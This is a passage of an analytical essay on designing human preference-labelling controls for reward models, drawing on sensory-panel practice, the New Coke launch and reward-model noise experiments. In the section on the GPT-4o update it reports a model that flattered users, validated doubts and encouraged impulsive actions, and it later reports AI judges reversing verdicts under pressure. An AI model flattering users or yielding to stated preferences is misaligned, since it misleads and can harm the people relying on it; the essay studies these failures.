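Random clicking would produce a similar figure. Suppose five people score every pair at random. The scale has no zero, so at least three of them must favour the same response, and three scores on the same side can't be more than two points apart. Every pair would therefore pass the filter. The weighted kappa of the remaining scores would be 0.82 or 0.89, depending on whether the formula counts the jump from −1 to 1 as one point or two. With three people instead of five, the filter would remove 72% of pairs, but kappa on the rest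 would still be about 0.8.

The labels from NVIDIA's annotators are clearly informative, because reward models trained on them did about ten points better than earlier models on two standard tests, scoring 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The kappa isn't evidence of this. An auditor needs the kappa from before filtering and the share of pairs that the filter removed.

The filter can also turn a split vote into a unanimous one. If five annotators give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, it keeps 1, 2 and 2. Their average of 1.67 rounds to 2, so the final label favors response 2 and omits the two annotators who preferred response 1. The retained scores can disagree about the winner only if they are a mix of −1 and 1, in which case their average rounds to zero. Wang and colleagues leave pairs with a label of zero out of reward model training, so the three retained annotators chose the same response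 in every pair the model is trained on.

NVIDIA gives two reasons for dropping pairs with large disagreements: the task may have been too subjective, or some annotators may have missed something important. These reasons call for different treatment. Removing the scores of two people who overlooked a bug in a piece of code makes the label more accurate, but removing the scores of two people who disliked a joke that three others enjoyed hides a real difference in taste. The filter makes more sense for programming and science than for creative writing, but NVIDIA applied it to everything.

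Weighted kappa was 0.857 for Translated's labels, which cluster around a tie, and 0.894–0.897 for Scale AI's, which show stronger preferences. The published figures imply that the typical gap between two retained annotators was just under one point for both Translated's labels and Scale AI's general-purpose ones. Translated's kappa was still lower because weighted kappa compares disagreement with the overall spread of the labels, and Translated's labels were less spread out.

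To separate taste from error, a developer needs to know who gave each label and how they answered elsewhere. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a true value plus three kinds of error:

label = true value + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + noise on the day

Having an annotator judge the same pair again shows how much their answers vary from one occasion to the next. An annotator's habits, such as calling every difference large, show up across many items. If people have different tastes, the true value varies from person to person, and Chew and colleagues propose a way to check whether a dataset better fits one shared truth or many individual ones. They tested their framework on a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of every component. That task has more definite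 answers than a choice between two jokes, so individual truths should matter more in preference labels.

### Reward models for more than one group

A reward model can represent disagreement by giving each response a separate score for each group. With two groups, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A over B) = w × σ(gap in group 1) + (1 − w) × σ(gap in group 2)

where w is the share of people in group 1 and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). For the split population, w is 0.6 and the gaps are 2.2 and −2.2, which gives 58%. Another design gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number, with a wide range for responses that divide people. Researchers had proposed versions of both by 2024. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, write that such methods have not yet reached widely available models.

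Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries, all from the PRISM dataset, said an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of answers. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. The researchers conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture this variety.

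The percentages alone don't show that people disagree. Answers averaged 40 words, so the 51% who left out truthfulness probably took it for granted or thought of something else first. Values that some people requested and others rejected, such as humanlike behaviour and strict safety rules, are better evidence of disagreement. But classifying the answers took judgement, and when two people did it independently, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.49. What people say they want may also differ from what they choose when they see two responses.

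Separate scores for each group are harder to learn than a single score because they require several labels from each annotator. If each annotator labels only one pair, a population split into groups with different preferences can produce the same data as a uniform one, and no reward model can distinguish them, however many scores it has. NVIDIA's annotators averaged 20 to 30 labels each, which is few enough that noise can create groups that look real.

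One remedy is to pull each group's estimates towards those for all groups combined, most strongly where data are scarce. Thomas and colleagues did this with Bradley–Terry models fitted to separate groups of foods. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 61.3% compared with 61.0% for the ordinary model. The method identified the best product in eight of 24 categories instead of six, but that difference could easily be luck. The same technique would work for groups of people, although, judging by the coffee study, the gain may be small.

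The developer also has to work out which group a new user belongs to, and asking the user directly would be quicker than inferring it from their choices. If one group chooses warm responses 70% of the time and an equally large group does so 30% of the time, it takes about nine choices on average to be 95% sure of someone's group.

A developer who trains a single model for everyone has to combine the groups' scores. Suppose response A scores 1 in a group with 60% of users and −1 in the other, while response C scores 0.1 in both. A has the higher average, 0.2, but C is better for whichever group is worse off. Whether to maximize the average or the worse-off group's score is a question of fairness that more labels can't settle. The groups' scores also may not be comparable, since a large Bradley–Terry gap reflects consistent choices, not necessarily strong feelings. A group of careful annotators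 would therefore count for more in the average than a group of careless ones with equally strong preferences.

Some apparent disagreement comes from the situation rather than the person. Many participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study distinguished between what an AI model should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone might want plain facts from a work assistant and a chatty companion in the evening. If the labels don't record the situation, that person will seem inconsistent. A developer who filters out inconsistent annotators may then remove someone whose preferences were clear.

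## Comparing a first impression with longer use

A preference label records what someone thinks of a response within minutes of reading it. Their opinion may change after a month of using the same model, just as a perfume that appeals in a shop can become tiresome by the evening.

Food companies can test either reaction. In a central-location test, people come to a hall or laboratory and try small samples that staff have prepared identically. NZIFST, New Zealand's food science institute, gives a typical size of 50 to 200 consumers and describes these tests as quick and usually cheaper than home-use tests, in which people take the product home for days or weeks, use it as they normally would and then answer questions. ASTM's drinks maker ran the cheaper central-location test first so that only a promising flavour would go on to the more expensive home-use test.

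### When the two tests disagree

Boutrolle and colleagues (2007) reported in *Central location test vs. home use test* that whether the two methods give the same result depends on the type of product. In *Consumer acceptance of cheese, influence of different testing conditions* (2004), 87 consumers rated six cheeses in a laboratory, at a central location and at home, and the setting had no significant effect on their ratings. The researchers suggest this may be because people already knew cheese well and didn't eat it as part of a natural meal in any of the settings. The study therefore gives little evidence about what happens when people finish the packet and buy another.

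Repeated use can change liking in either direction. People can come to enjoy something unfamiliar, as many do with black coffee. They also often get bored with a distinctive food they eat every day, though they rarely tire of bread. This boredom builds up over days or weeks, unlike fatigue within one session, so breaks between samples don't prevent it.

Perfume also changes physically. Its ingredients evaporate at different speeds, so in the first minute a paper strip smells mostly of the lightest ones, such as citrus. After several hours on skin, those have largely gone and heavier woods, resins and musks remain. Skin is also warmer than paper and has its own oils and smell. Someone who loves a perfume on the strip but dislikes it on their wrist that evening hasn't necessarily changed their mind, because the two smells are different.

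*First impression versus extended usage* attributes the fragrance industry's reliance on sniff tests to cost, short deadlines and perfumers' reluctance to have their work tested. It suggests that sniff tests may be less reliable for perfume than people had realised. *Improving consumer fragrance testing* reports that sniff tests and home-use tests sometimes lead to quite different conclusions, and recommends paying for home-use tests when the aim is to pick a winner.

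Text doesn't evaporate like a fragrance, but users can tire of a model's habits, as annotators do, and some faults take time to appear, such as code that breaks a week later.

### The Pepsi Challenge and New Coke

In the Pepsi Challenge, a promotion that began in 1975, shoppers tried two colas from unmarked cups and then learned which one they had picked. Pepsi won by only 52 to 48, according to *Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024), which summarises a book on the episode by Thomas Oliver. But *Promise, Trust and Betrayal* (Levy and Young, 2020) reports that Pepsi led by as much as 10 to 15 points in Coca-Cola's own blind tests, and that Coca-Cola's chemists spent two years looking for a formula that would beat it.

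Coca-Cola tested its new taste on more than 190,000 people in 25 cities in the US and Canada between 1981 and 1984, as TIME reported at the launch in *Fiddling with the Real Thing*. On 23 April 1985 the company announced that the new drink would replace the old one. By June its hotline was getting 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, according to the company's history, *New Coke*. Levy and Young put the number at 8,000 a day, but they date the complaints to March, before the launch. On 11 July, after 79 days, the company announced the return of the old formula as Coca-Cola Classic.

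The table combines the results that TIME and Kohavi give.

| Comparison | Drinks unmarked | Drinks identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Coke and old Coke, before the launch | New Coke ahead, 55–45 | New Coke ahead, 61–39 |
| New Coke and Pepsi, before the launch | New Coke ahead by 6–8 points | Not reported |
| New Coke and Pepsi, after the launch | New Coke ahead | Pepsi far ahead |

One popular explanation, which Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* helped to spread, is that people enjoy a sweeter drink for a sip or two but tire of it over a whole can. Coca-Cola had used this argument against the Pepsi Challenge, with the message "One sip is not enough". According to Kohavi, the company also sent 200 households that drank a lot of soft drinks two cases each of a trial version in ordinary Coke bottles, telling them only that it was "processed differently". The households overwhelmingly approved.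 But the trial took place before the company settled on its final formula in September 1984, so their approval doesn't prove that people would have enjoyed drinking cases of the final version.

The timing also counts against the sip explanation. Levy and Young report more than 1,000 calls a day within a week of the launch, which is too soon for most people to have drunk enough to tire of the taste. Sweetness can't explain the last row of the table either, because the drinks were the same whether or not people knew which was which.

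Attachment to the original drink fits the evidence better. Greenwald's *Coca-Cola's Big Fizzle* (TIME, July 1985) reports that Gay Mullins, who founded the protest group Old Cola Drinkers of America, twice preferred new Coke in blind tests. Coca-Cola also ran tests with the name showing, and the new drink's lead grew. But its marketing chief, Ira Herbert, admitted to TIME that the company had failed to make clear that choosing the new drink meant never tasting the old one again. Levy and Young argue that customers reacted to a broken promise, since the company had advertised for decades that its secret formula never changed.

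A longer home-use test would have missed this too, as long as people could still buy old Coke. The company needed to ask people whether they would give up the old drink for the new one. More tasters wouldn't have helped. If all 190,000 people had compared the same two drinks, the margin of error would have been about 0.2 percentage points, and 45% of them would still have preferred the drink the company was about to withdraw.

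### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. The company began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday the 27th it could see that the model was flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

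Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The results looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

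In sensory-testing terms, OpenAI asked trained assessors and consumers different questions, then gave the consumers' liking more weight than a fault the assessors had partly described. Nobody had measured flattery directly. A descriptive panel that rated it on a scale might have quantified the assessors' vague unease.

In its explanation of the cause, OpenAI said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in training. It also used the same kind of clicks as one measure of success in A/B tests, and a test that resembles the training target can easily have the same faults. Coca-Cola similarly developed a formula to win blind tests and then used blind tests to confirm that it was better.

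Coca-Cola's customers objected mainly to losing the old drink, whereas OpenAI objected to the new model's behaviour, which could harm people who enjoyed it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That explanation may be right, but the update was public too briefly to show whether users would have tired of it. Some might have gone on liking the flattery for months, so a longer test that measured only liking could also have missed the problem.

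A closer match to the protests of 1985 came that August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

### What changes after weeks with a chatbot

The best evidence on how liking changes comes from a trial of warm and cold chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal activity and randomly assigned each person to one. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

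After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. If both trends continued in a straight line, which they might not, the gap would close after about six weeks. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the warm and cold versions at any point in the month.

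Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of warmth in the long run. Their data support this, but the warm versions were still ahead at the end. A test of only the first session would have identified the right winner on engagement but shown a lead nearly three times as large as the one at week four. Moderate warmth did best throughout, so a developer who kept increasing warmth would have gone too far even when judged by first impressions.

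The trial also measured wanting separately from liking, by asking how sad people felt when their conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month, even as the appeal of the warm versions declined. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, and they treat this pattern as a signal of dependency. On its own, the figure is weak evidence, because wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern.

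Flattery can also affect where people turn for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters with a flattering AI and others with a neutral one. Both groups were more inclined to ask close friends and family for advice than to ask AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the group with the flattering AI. The effect is small and concerns what people said they would do. It appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

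Developers should therefore be careful about using retention, the share of users who keep coming back, as a measure of long-term quality. A biscuit maker can reasonably treat a second purchase as a good sign, but people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have become attached to it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warm version of a chatbot brought no measurable benefit to mental or social health.

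### Running a multi-day comparison

These experiments don't show how well an ordinary preference label predicts what people want later. Kirk and colleagues' participants, for example, each used one version and never chose between two. A developer could test this by giving half of a group model A for five working days and then model B for five, while the other half used B first. Both models would be unnamed and have the same interface. People would use them for their own work, because they often notice errors only when they rely on an answer. On the first day, everyone would also label a few ordinary pairs of responses from A and B. The developer could then compare each person's first-day labels with their later choice.

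The final question could be which model participants want to keep, and a month's free access to their choice would give them a reason to answer carefully. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) points out that a choice made straight after a conversation may reflect only the most recent experience, so it's better to wait a few days before asking.

The developer should record other outcomes as well as liking, such as whether the code ran or whether the user had to rewrite the email. *Tailored to you* (2026) measures regret by asking people, after five days with a chatbot, whether they were right to share personal information with it and would do so again. It measures over-reliance with a paid task, listing up to 20 uses for a paperclip, instead of asking people to judge their own dependence.

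People who have spent a week with model A may miss it when they switch to model B, a form of carry-over that balancing the order doesn't always remove. Giving each person only one model avoids this but takes more people, especially if the difference shrinks with use. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the developer needs about 110 people per model for a 90% chance of detecting an 11-point difference, and about 820 per model for a 4-point difference.

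Even the design in which everyone tries both models takes more than two weeks to produce results, and by then the developer may have replaced one of the models. It also yields very few comparisons for the time involved. By ISO's calculation, detecting a 60:40 preference takes 259 people. At ten minutes a day for ten days, they would spend about 430 hours comparing one pair of models. In that time, annotators could compare about 6,500 pairs of responses at four minutes each. And because the preference applies to a whole model, a reward model can't learn from it which responses were responsible, unless the developer varies one trait at a time, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth.

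The developer also has much less control than in a single labelling session. People skip days, bring tasks of different difficulty and use other chatbots in between. Some drop out, and they may be the ones who disliked the model. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89% of people finished. If the other 11% would have rated a model 30 and everyone else rated it 60, losing them would raise its average from 56.7 to 60. That 3.3-point rise is almost as large as the 4-point lead that warmth still had after a month. The developer should compare how many people drop out under each model and ask those who leave for a final rating.

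## Deciding which controls a labelling budget should pay for

Each judgement a developer uses for a check leaves one fewer new pair for training the reward model. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much damage wrong labels do and which errors the check can find.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

After the human swapping study, Wu deliberately reversed labels in the 160,800 training pairs of Anthropic's dataset, at levels from none to 50%, and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. At each level, Wu trained several copies of two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

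Reversing 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy at choosing the right response by only 0.9 percentage points. The drop was 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30%, and 17.4 points at 50%, where accuracy fell to chance. But even with 10% reversed, DeBERTa disagreed with the model trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

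Wu also measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. It halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. A reward model that fits its labels correctly will learn a smaller gap when some are reversed. Reversing 20% of labels at random turns a 90–10 preference into 74–26, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. Halving every score doesn't change which response scores highest.

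A more practical test is whether the reward model still picks good responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted models to select among them, and scored the selections with the clean model. Selecting with a model trained on clean labels raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, because labels contain no information when half of them are reversed. Yet even the model trained on those labels gave its own selections higher scores as N grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving. The clean model's scores are also an imperfect measure of quality, because it learned from the same dataset and has any faults the dataset taught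 it.

Which labels Wu reversed mattered more than which of the two models was used. In two further tests, Wu reversed 30% of labels, choosing either the easy pairs, which had the largest score gaps, or the close pairs, which had the smallest. Reversing the easy pairs changed DeBERTa's preference on 23% of test pairs, while reversing the close pairs changed it on 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random.

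Real annotators have most trouble with close pairs, but one who can't decide and guesses will still be right half the time. Wu instead reversed every label in the chosen group, which is closer to a project in which everyone decides close calls the same wrong way, for example by picking the longer response. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested something more like guessing. It drew 300,000 labels at random from a Bradley–Terry model, which makes errors most common on close pairs, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the error-free ones. Reward models still improved with more data in much the same pattern, though they seemed to need more comparisons before the pattern became clear.

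### Random error and systematic bias

Reward models also tolerated a good deal of random error in other experiments. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of labels in four datasets and trained four models on each. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are reversed. That description is generous, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that falls from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's score on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 80.4%.

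Labelling more pairs averages out random errors but not a bias that annotators share. Suppose that on some pairs the shorter response is better, but 60% of annotators choose the longer one. A single annotator is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time, so more labels make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to add a bonus to the score of every long response, and more data of the same kind only makes its estimate of that bonus more precise.

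Statistical corrections have the same limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for models trained directly on preference labels, for use when a known share ε of labels is reversed:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

The formula subtracts the expected contribution of the reversed labels. It assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabelled, so it can't correct for labellers' preference for long answers. A developer also can't set the error rate ε to the rate at which repeated labels disagree, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for people varying on close pairs, and the correction would count that variation twice.

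A control that finds a bias shared by the labellers is generally worth more than one that removes a few random errors, because collecting more pairs won't remove the bias.

### Three labels on one pair, or one label on three

If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). This costs three times as much as using one annotator, and the developer could spend the same money on labelling three times as many pairs once each.

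In a common approximation, a label that is right with probability p is worth (2p − 1)² of a perfect one. A budget of 3,000 judgements can label 3,000 pairs once each at 80% accuracy, or 1,000 pairs by majority vote of three at 89.6%. The single labels are worth 1,080 perfect labels and the majority labels about 627, so labelling new pairs is the better use of the budget.

The training experiments support the same conclusion, although combining them is crude. Labelling each pair three times leaves a third as many pairs, or about 1.6 fewer doublings of the dataset. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling for summaries, and they measured 2.4–4.7 points on the dataset that gained most from extra data. The smaller dataset would therefore lower accuracy by roughly 2 to 7 points. In Wu's experiment, cutting the reversed labels from 20% to 10% gained 1.6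 points.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges on 50,000 labels, using either 50,000 pairs labelled once or 5,000 pairs labelled ten times. With Gemma-2-9B, the best judge trained on single labels agreed with the majority verdict on 87% of test pairs, compared with 83% for the best one trained on repeated labels. But the single-label judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the repeated-label judges with ordinary supervised training, so the method may explain some of the difference. One of the four single-label judges also did slightly worse than its repeated-label counterpart, and all the labels came from another AI model.

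*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used existing datasets with several votes per item and tried to predict how the rest of a panel would vote. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant at 14. A second extra vote on the same item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

Labelling more pairs once each is not always the best use of a budget. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan and Lipton (2017) proved that single labels are better when annotators' quality exceeds a threshold, so repeated labels may be better when annotators are poor. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), methods that relabelled an item several times tended to beat methods that trusted one supposedly best annotator. New pairs also have to be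 worth labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set gained almost nothing.

Repeated labels are more useful on test pairs, which the developer uses to measure the finished reward model. If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, a real five-point fall in accuracy shows up as three points, or as four if each label is the majority vote of three annotators. Evaluation studies disagree about how much to repeat labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rating twice as many documents once each gives steadier rankings than rating each document twice.

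### A plan for 20,000 judgements

Suppose 500 annotators make 40 judgements each. The items in every pair are randomly assigned to sides, and 10% of the judgements are used for checks. A separate group of 200 users, who never see the guidelines, judge five ordinary pairs each.

| Use | Judgements | Smallest problem with about a 90% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New pairs, sides at random | 18,000 | An average lean of 52:48 towards one side |
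| Repeats (5%) | 1,000 | A fall in agreement from 80% to 71% between the first and second half of the run |
| Reference pairs (3%) | 600 | A fall from 85% to 80% in the share choosing the expected response |
| Near-identical pairs (2%) | 400 | A 59:41 lean towards one side on close calls |
| **Annotators' total** | **20,000** | |
| Separate user sample | 1,000 | A seven-point difference from annotators in, say, how often people choose the longer response |

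The percentages, group sizes and starting rates of 80% and 85% are illustrative. The detection figures are calculated from them using standard sample-size formulas, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They assume that 20% of near-identical pairs end in a tie and that people differ only moderately in their habits. A developer should replace all of these with numbers from a pilot. Repeats and reference pairs together take 8% of judgements, close to the 9% that olive oil panels are advised to use for checks.

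Some of these checks are weak. The reference pairs could detect a fall to 80% over the whole run, but if they are spread over six weeks, the 100 judgements from a single week would reliably reveal only a fall to about 72% or lower. If half the near-identical pairs differ in one feature, such as bullet points, the developer could detect a preference for bullets of about 63:37 but would often miss a smaller one. Each annotator gets only two repeats, so the plan can measure the consistency of the group but not of each person.

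How small a fall a check can detect depends on the number of reference judgements, not their percentage of the run. In a run of 2,000 judgements, 3% is 60 reference judgements, enough to reliably detect a fall from 85% to about 68% but not a smaller one. A small project should therefore run fewer kinds of check, with more judgements in each. It should keep random order because that uses no judgements.

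At four minutes each, the 2,000 checks take about 133 hours and the user sample another 67. Training on 18,000 pairs instead of 20,000 gives up about 0.15 of a doubling in data, which at the rates above lowers the reward model's accuracy only slightly, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The cost in dollars is harder to estimate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a cost of $0.10–0.70 a pair, which would put the checks at $200–1,400, but its annotators spent as little as ten seconds on some pairs, and specialists cost far more.

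The user sample is the easiest control to cut but probably the one most worth keeping, because checking annotators against each other can't show whether users agree with them. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of annotators labelled the same items and reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of them. Two random halves of a single pool would also disagree on some items, so not all of this disagreement reflects a difference between the pools. Both pools' labels ranked six models in the same order, so a developer who compared only the rankings would have missed the disagreement. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, warns that most human comparisons of models involve preferences too small to detect reliably with the number of judgements collected. Similarly, finding no difference in a sample of 200 users doesn't show that users and annotators agree.

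### What published protocols leave out

If a technical report doesn't mention repeats, an auditor can't conclude that nobody ran them. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology. The papers described annotator recruitment for 90% of tasks but mentioned training for only 19%, and released guidelines for 34%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say they do not treat missing information as evidence that a practice was absent.

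The largest developers have also become less forthcoming. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed public documents for six model families from five companies. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes how the company screened contractors and encouraged them to record ties, which it then dropped from training. Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI selected annotators or filtered their labels for GPT-4 and later models, so the company may have kept, improved or abandoned its earlier controls.

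The ratings in the next table are judgements rather than measurements, and the last column describes only what developers and researchers disclose.

| Panel method | Extra cost | Evidence that it transfers to text | In published labelling protocols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting and training judges | Screening and training time | Good for facts, doubtful for taste | Common, with few details |
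| Hiding the source | Very little | Plausible, hardly tested | Rarely described |
| Balanced or random order | No extra judgements | Strong for AI judges, moderate for people | Sometimes described |
| A tie option | No extra judgements | Good; annotators use it often | Sometimes |
| Several judges per sample | Two or more times the labels | Good for test pairs, weak for training pairs | Fairly common in public datasets |
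| Repeats | 5% of judgements | Good, but from small studies | Rare |
| Reference samples | 3% of judgements | Good for facts, weaker for taste | Occasional |
| Identical samples | 2% of judgements | Needs near-identical texts; little tested | Very rare |
| Session limits | Slower delivery | Mixed | Rarely described |
| Separate consumer panel | 1,000 extra judgements | Good | Rare |
| Home-use test | About 430 hours per pair of models | Good for warmth, little else tested | Very rare |

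A few projects disclose more than most. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports using a tie option, repeats and attention checks, and excluding 151 of 972 judgements. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which two people with relevant graduate degrees and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs. Three doctoral students labelled every pair for *Omni-Reward* (2025), which discarded 15% of them for conflicting preferences. Reporting that figure lets readers see how much disagreement the filter removed.

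Reference checks are probably more common than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues say the industry currently relies mainly on expert checks to monitor annotators, although few companies publish the results. An auditor with access to the company should ask for the records of each control. Learning that the company skipped a control, or ran it but kept no records, is more useful than getting no answer, and the two problems need different fixes.

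### If AI judges and automatic checks replace people

Collecting human comparisons carefully still matters because developers need them to check whether an AI judge's preferences match those of the people it stands in for. Developers do need fewer human comparisons than before, since they increasingly use AI judges, which are cheap and don't get tired, and train models on mathematics and programming tasks that software can check.

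Cai and colleagues show how AI judges can reduce the number of human labels needed to rank models. They corrected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 AI judges for position bias, then used a small number of human comparisons to adjust the result. A developer ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone has to estimate 19 score differences. If people rank the models as the AI judges collectively do, and differ only in how strongly they prefer one to another, the developer has to estimate only one number from the human comparisons. By Cai and colleagues' formula, this takes about one nineteenth as many human comparisons for the same expected error. If people's preferences differ from the AI judges' in some other way, the judges introduce an error that more human labels can't remove unless the method also gives the judges less weight, which Cai and colleagues' method can do.

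AI judges therefore need most of the same controls. Showing both orders matters even more, since some judges reverse their choice on a large share of pairs when the order is swapped. Near-identical pairs can reveal whether a judge favours bullet points or longer answers. Reference pairs should be rerun whenever the judge's model or prompt changes, because an update can suddenly shift its standards. Repeating a pair unchanged is less useful, since a judge set to answer without randomness will usually give the same answer. Rewording the instructions is a better test. Three copies of one model also make the same mistakes, so their majority vote may be hardly more accurate than a single copy's answer.

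The developer should also hide which response it hopes will win. When Wu told AI judges that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical judge switched 91% of the time. The 13 models tested are no longer among the strongest, but hiding the preference costs nothing.

Software that checks answers has no position bias, but it can still accept a bad answer, such as a program with a bug that the tests don't cover. Developers can test the checker on answers with known faults, which serve the same purpose as reference pairs. If it rejects all of 200 faulty programs, the developer can be 95% confident that it would accept no more than about 1.5% of similar ones. Other kinds of fault could still get through, and the checker doesn't measure whether a user could follow the explanation that came with the code.
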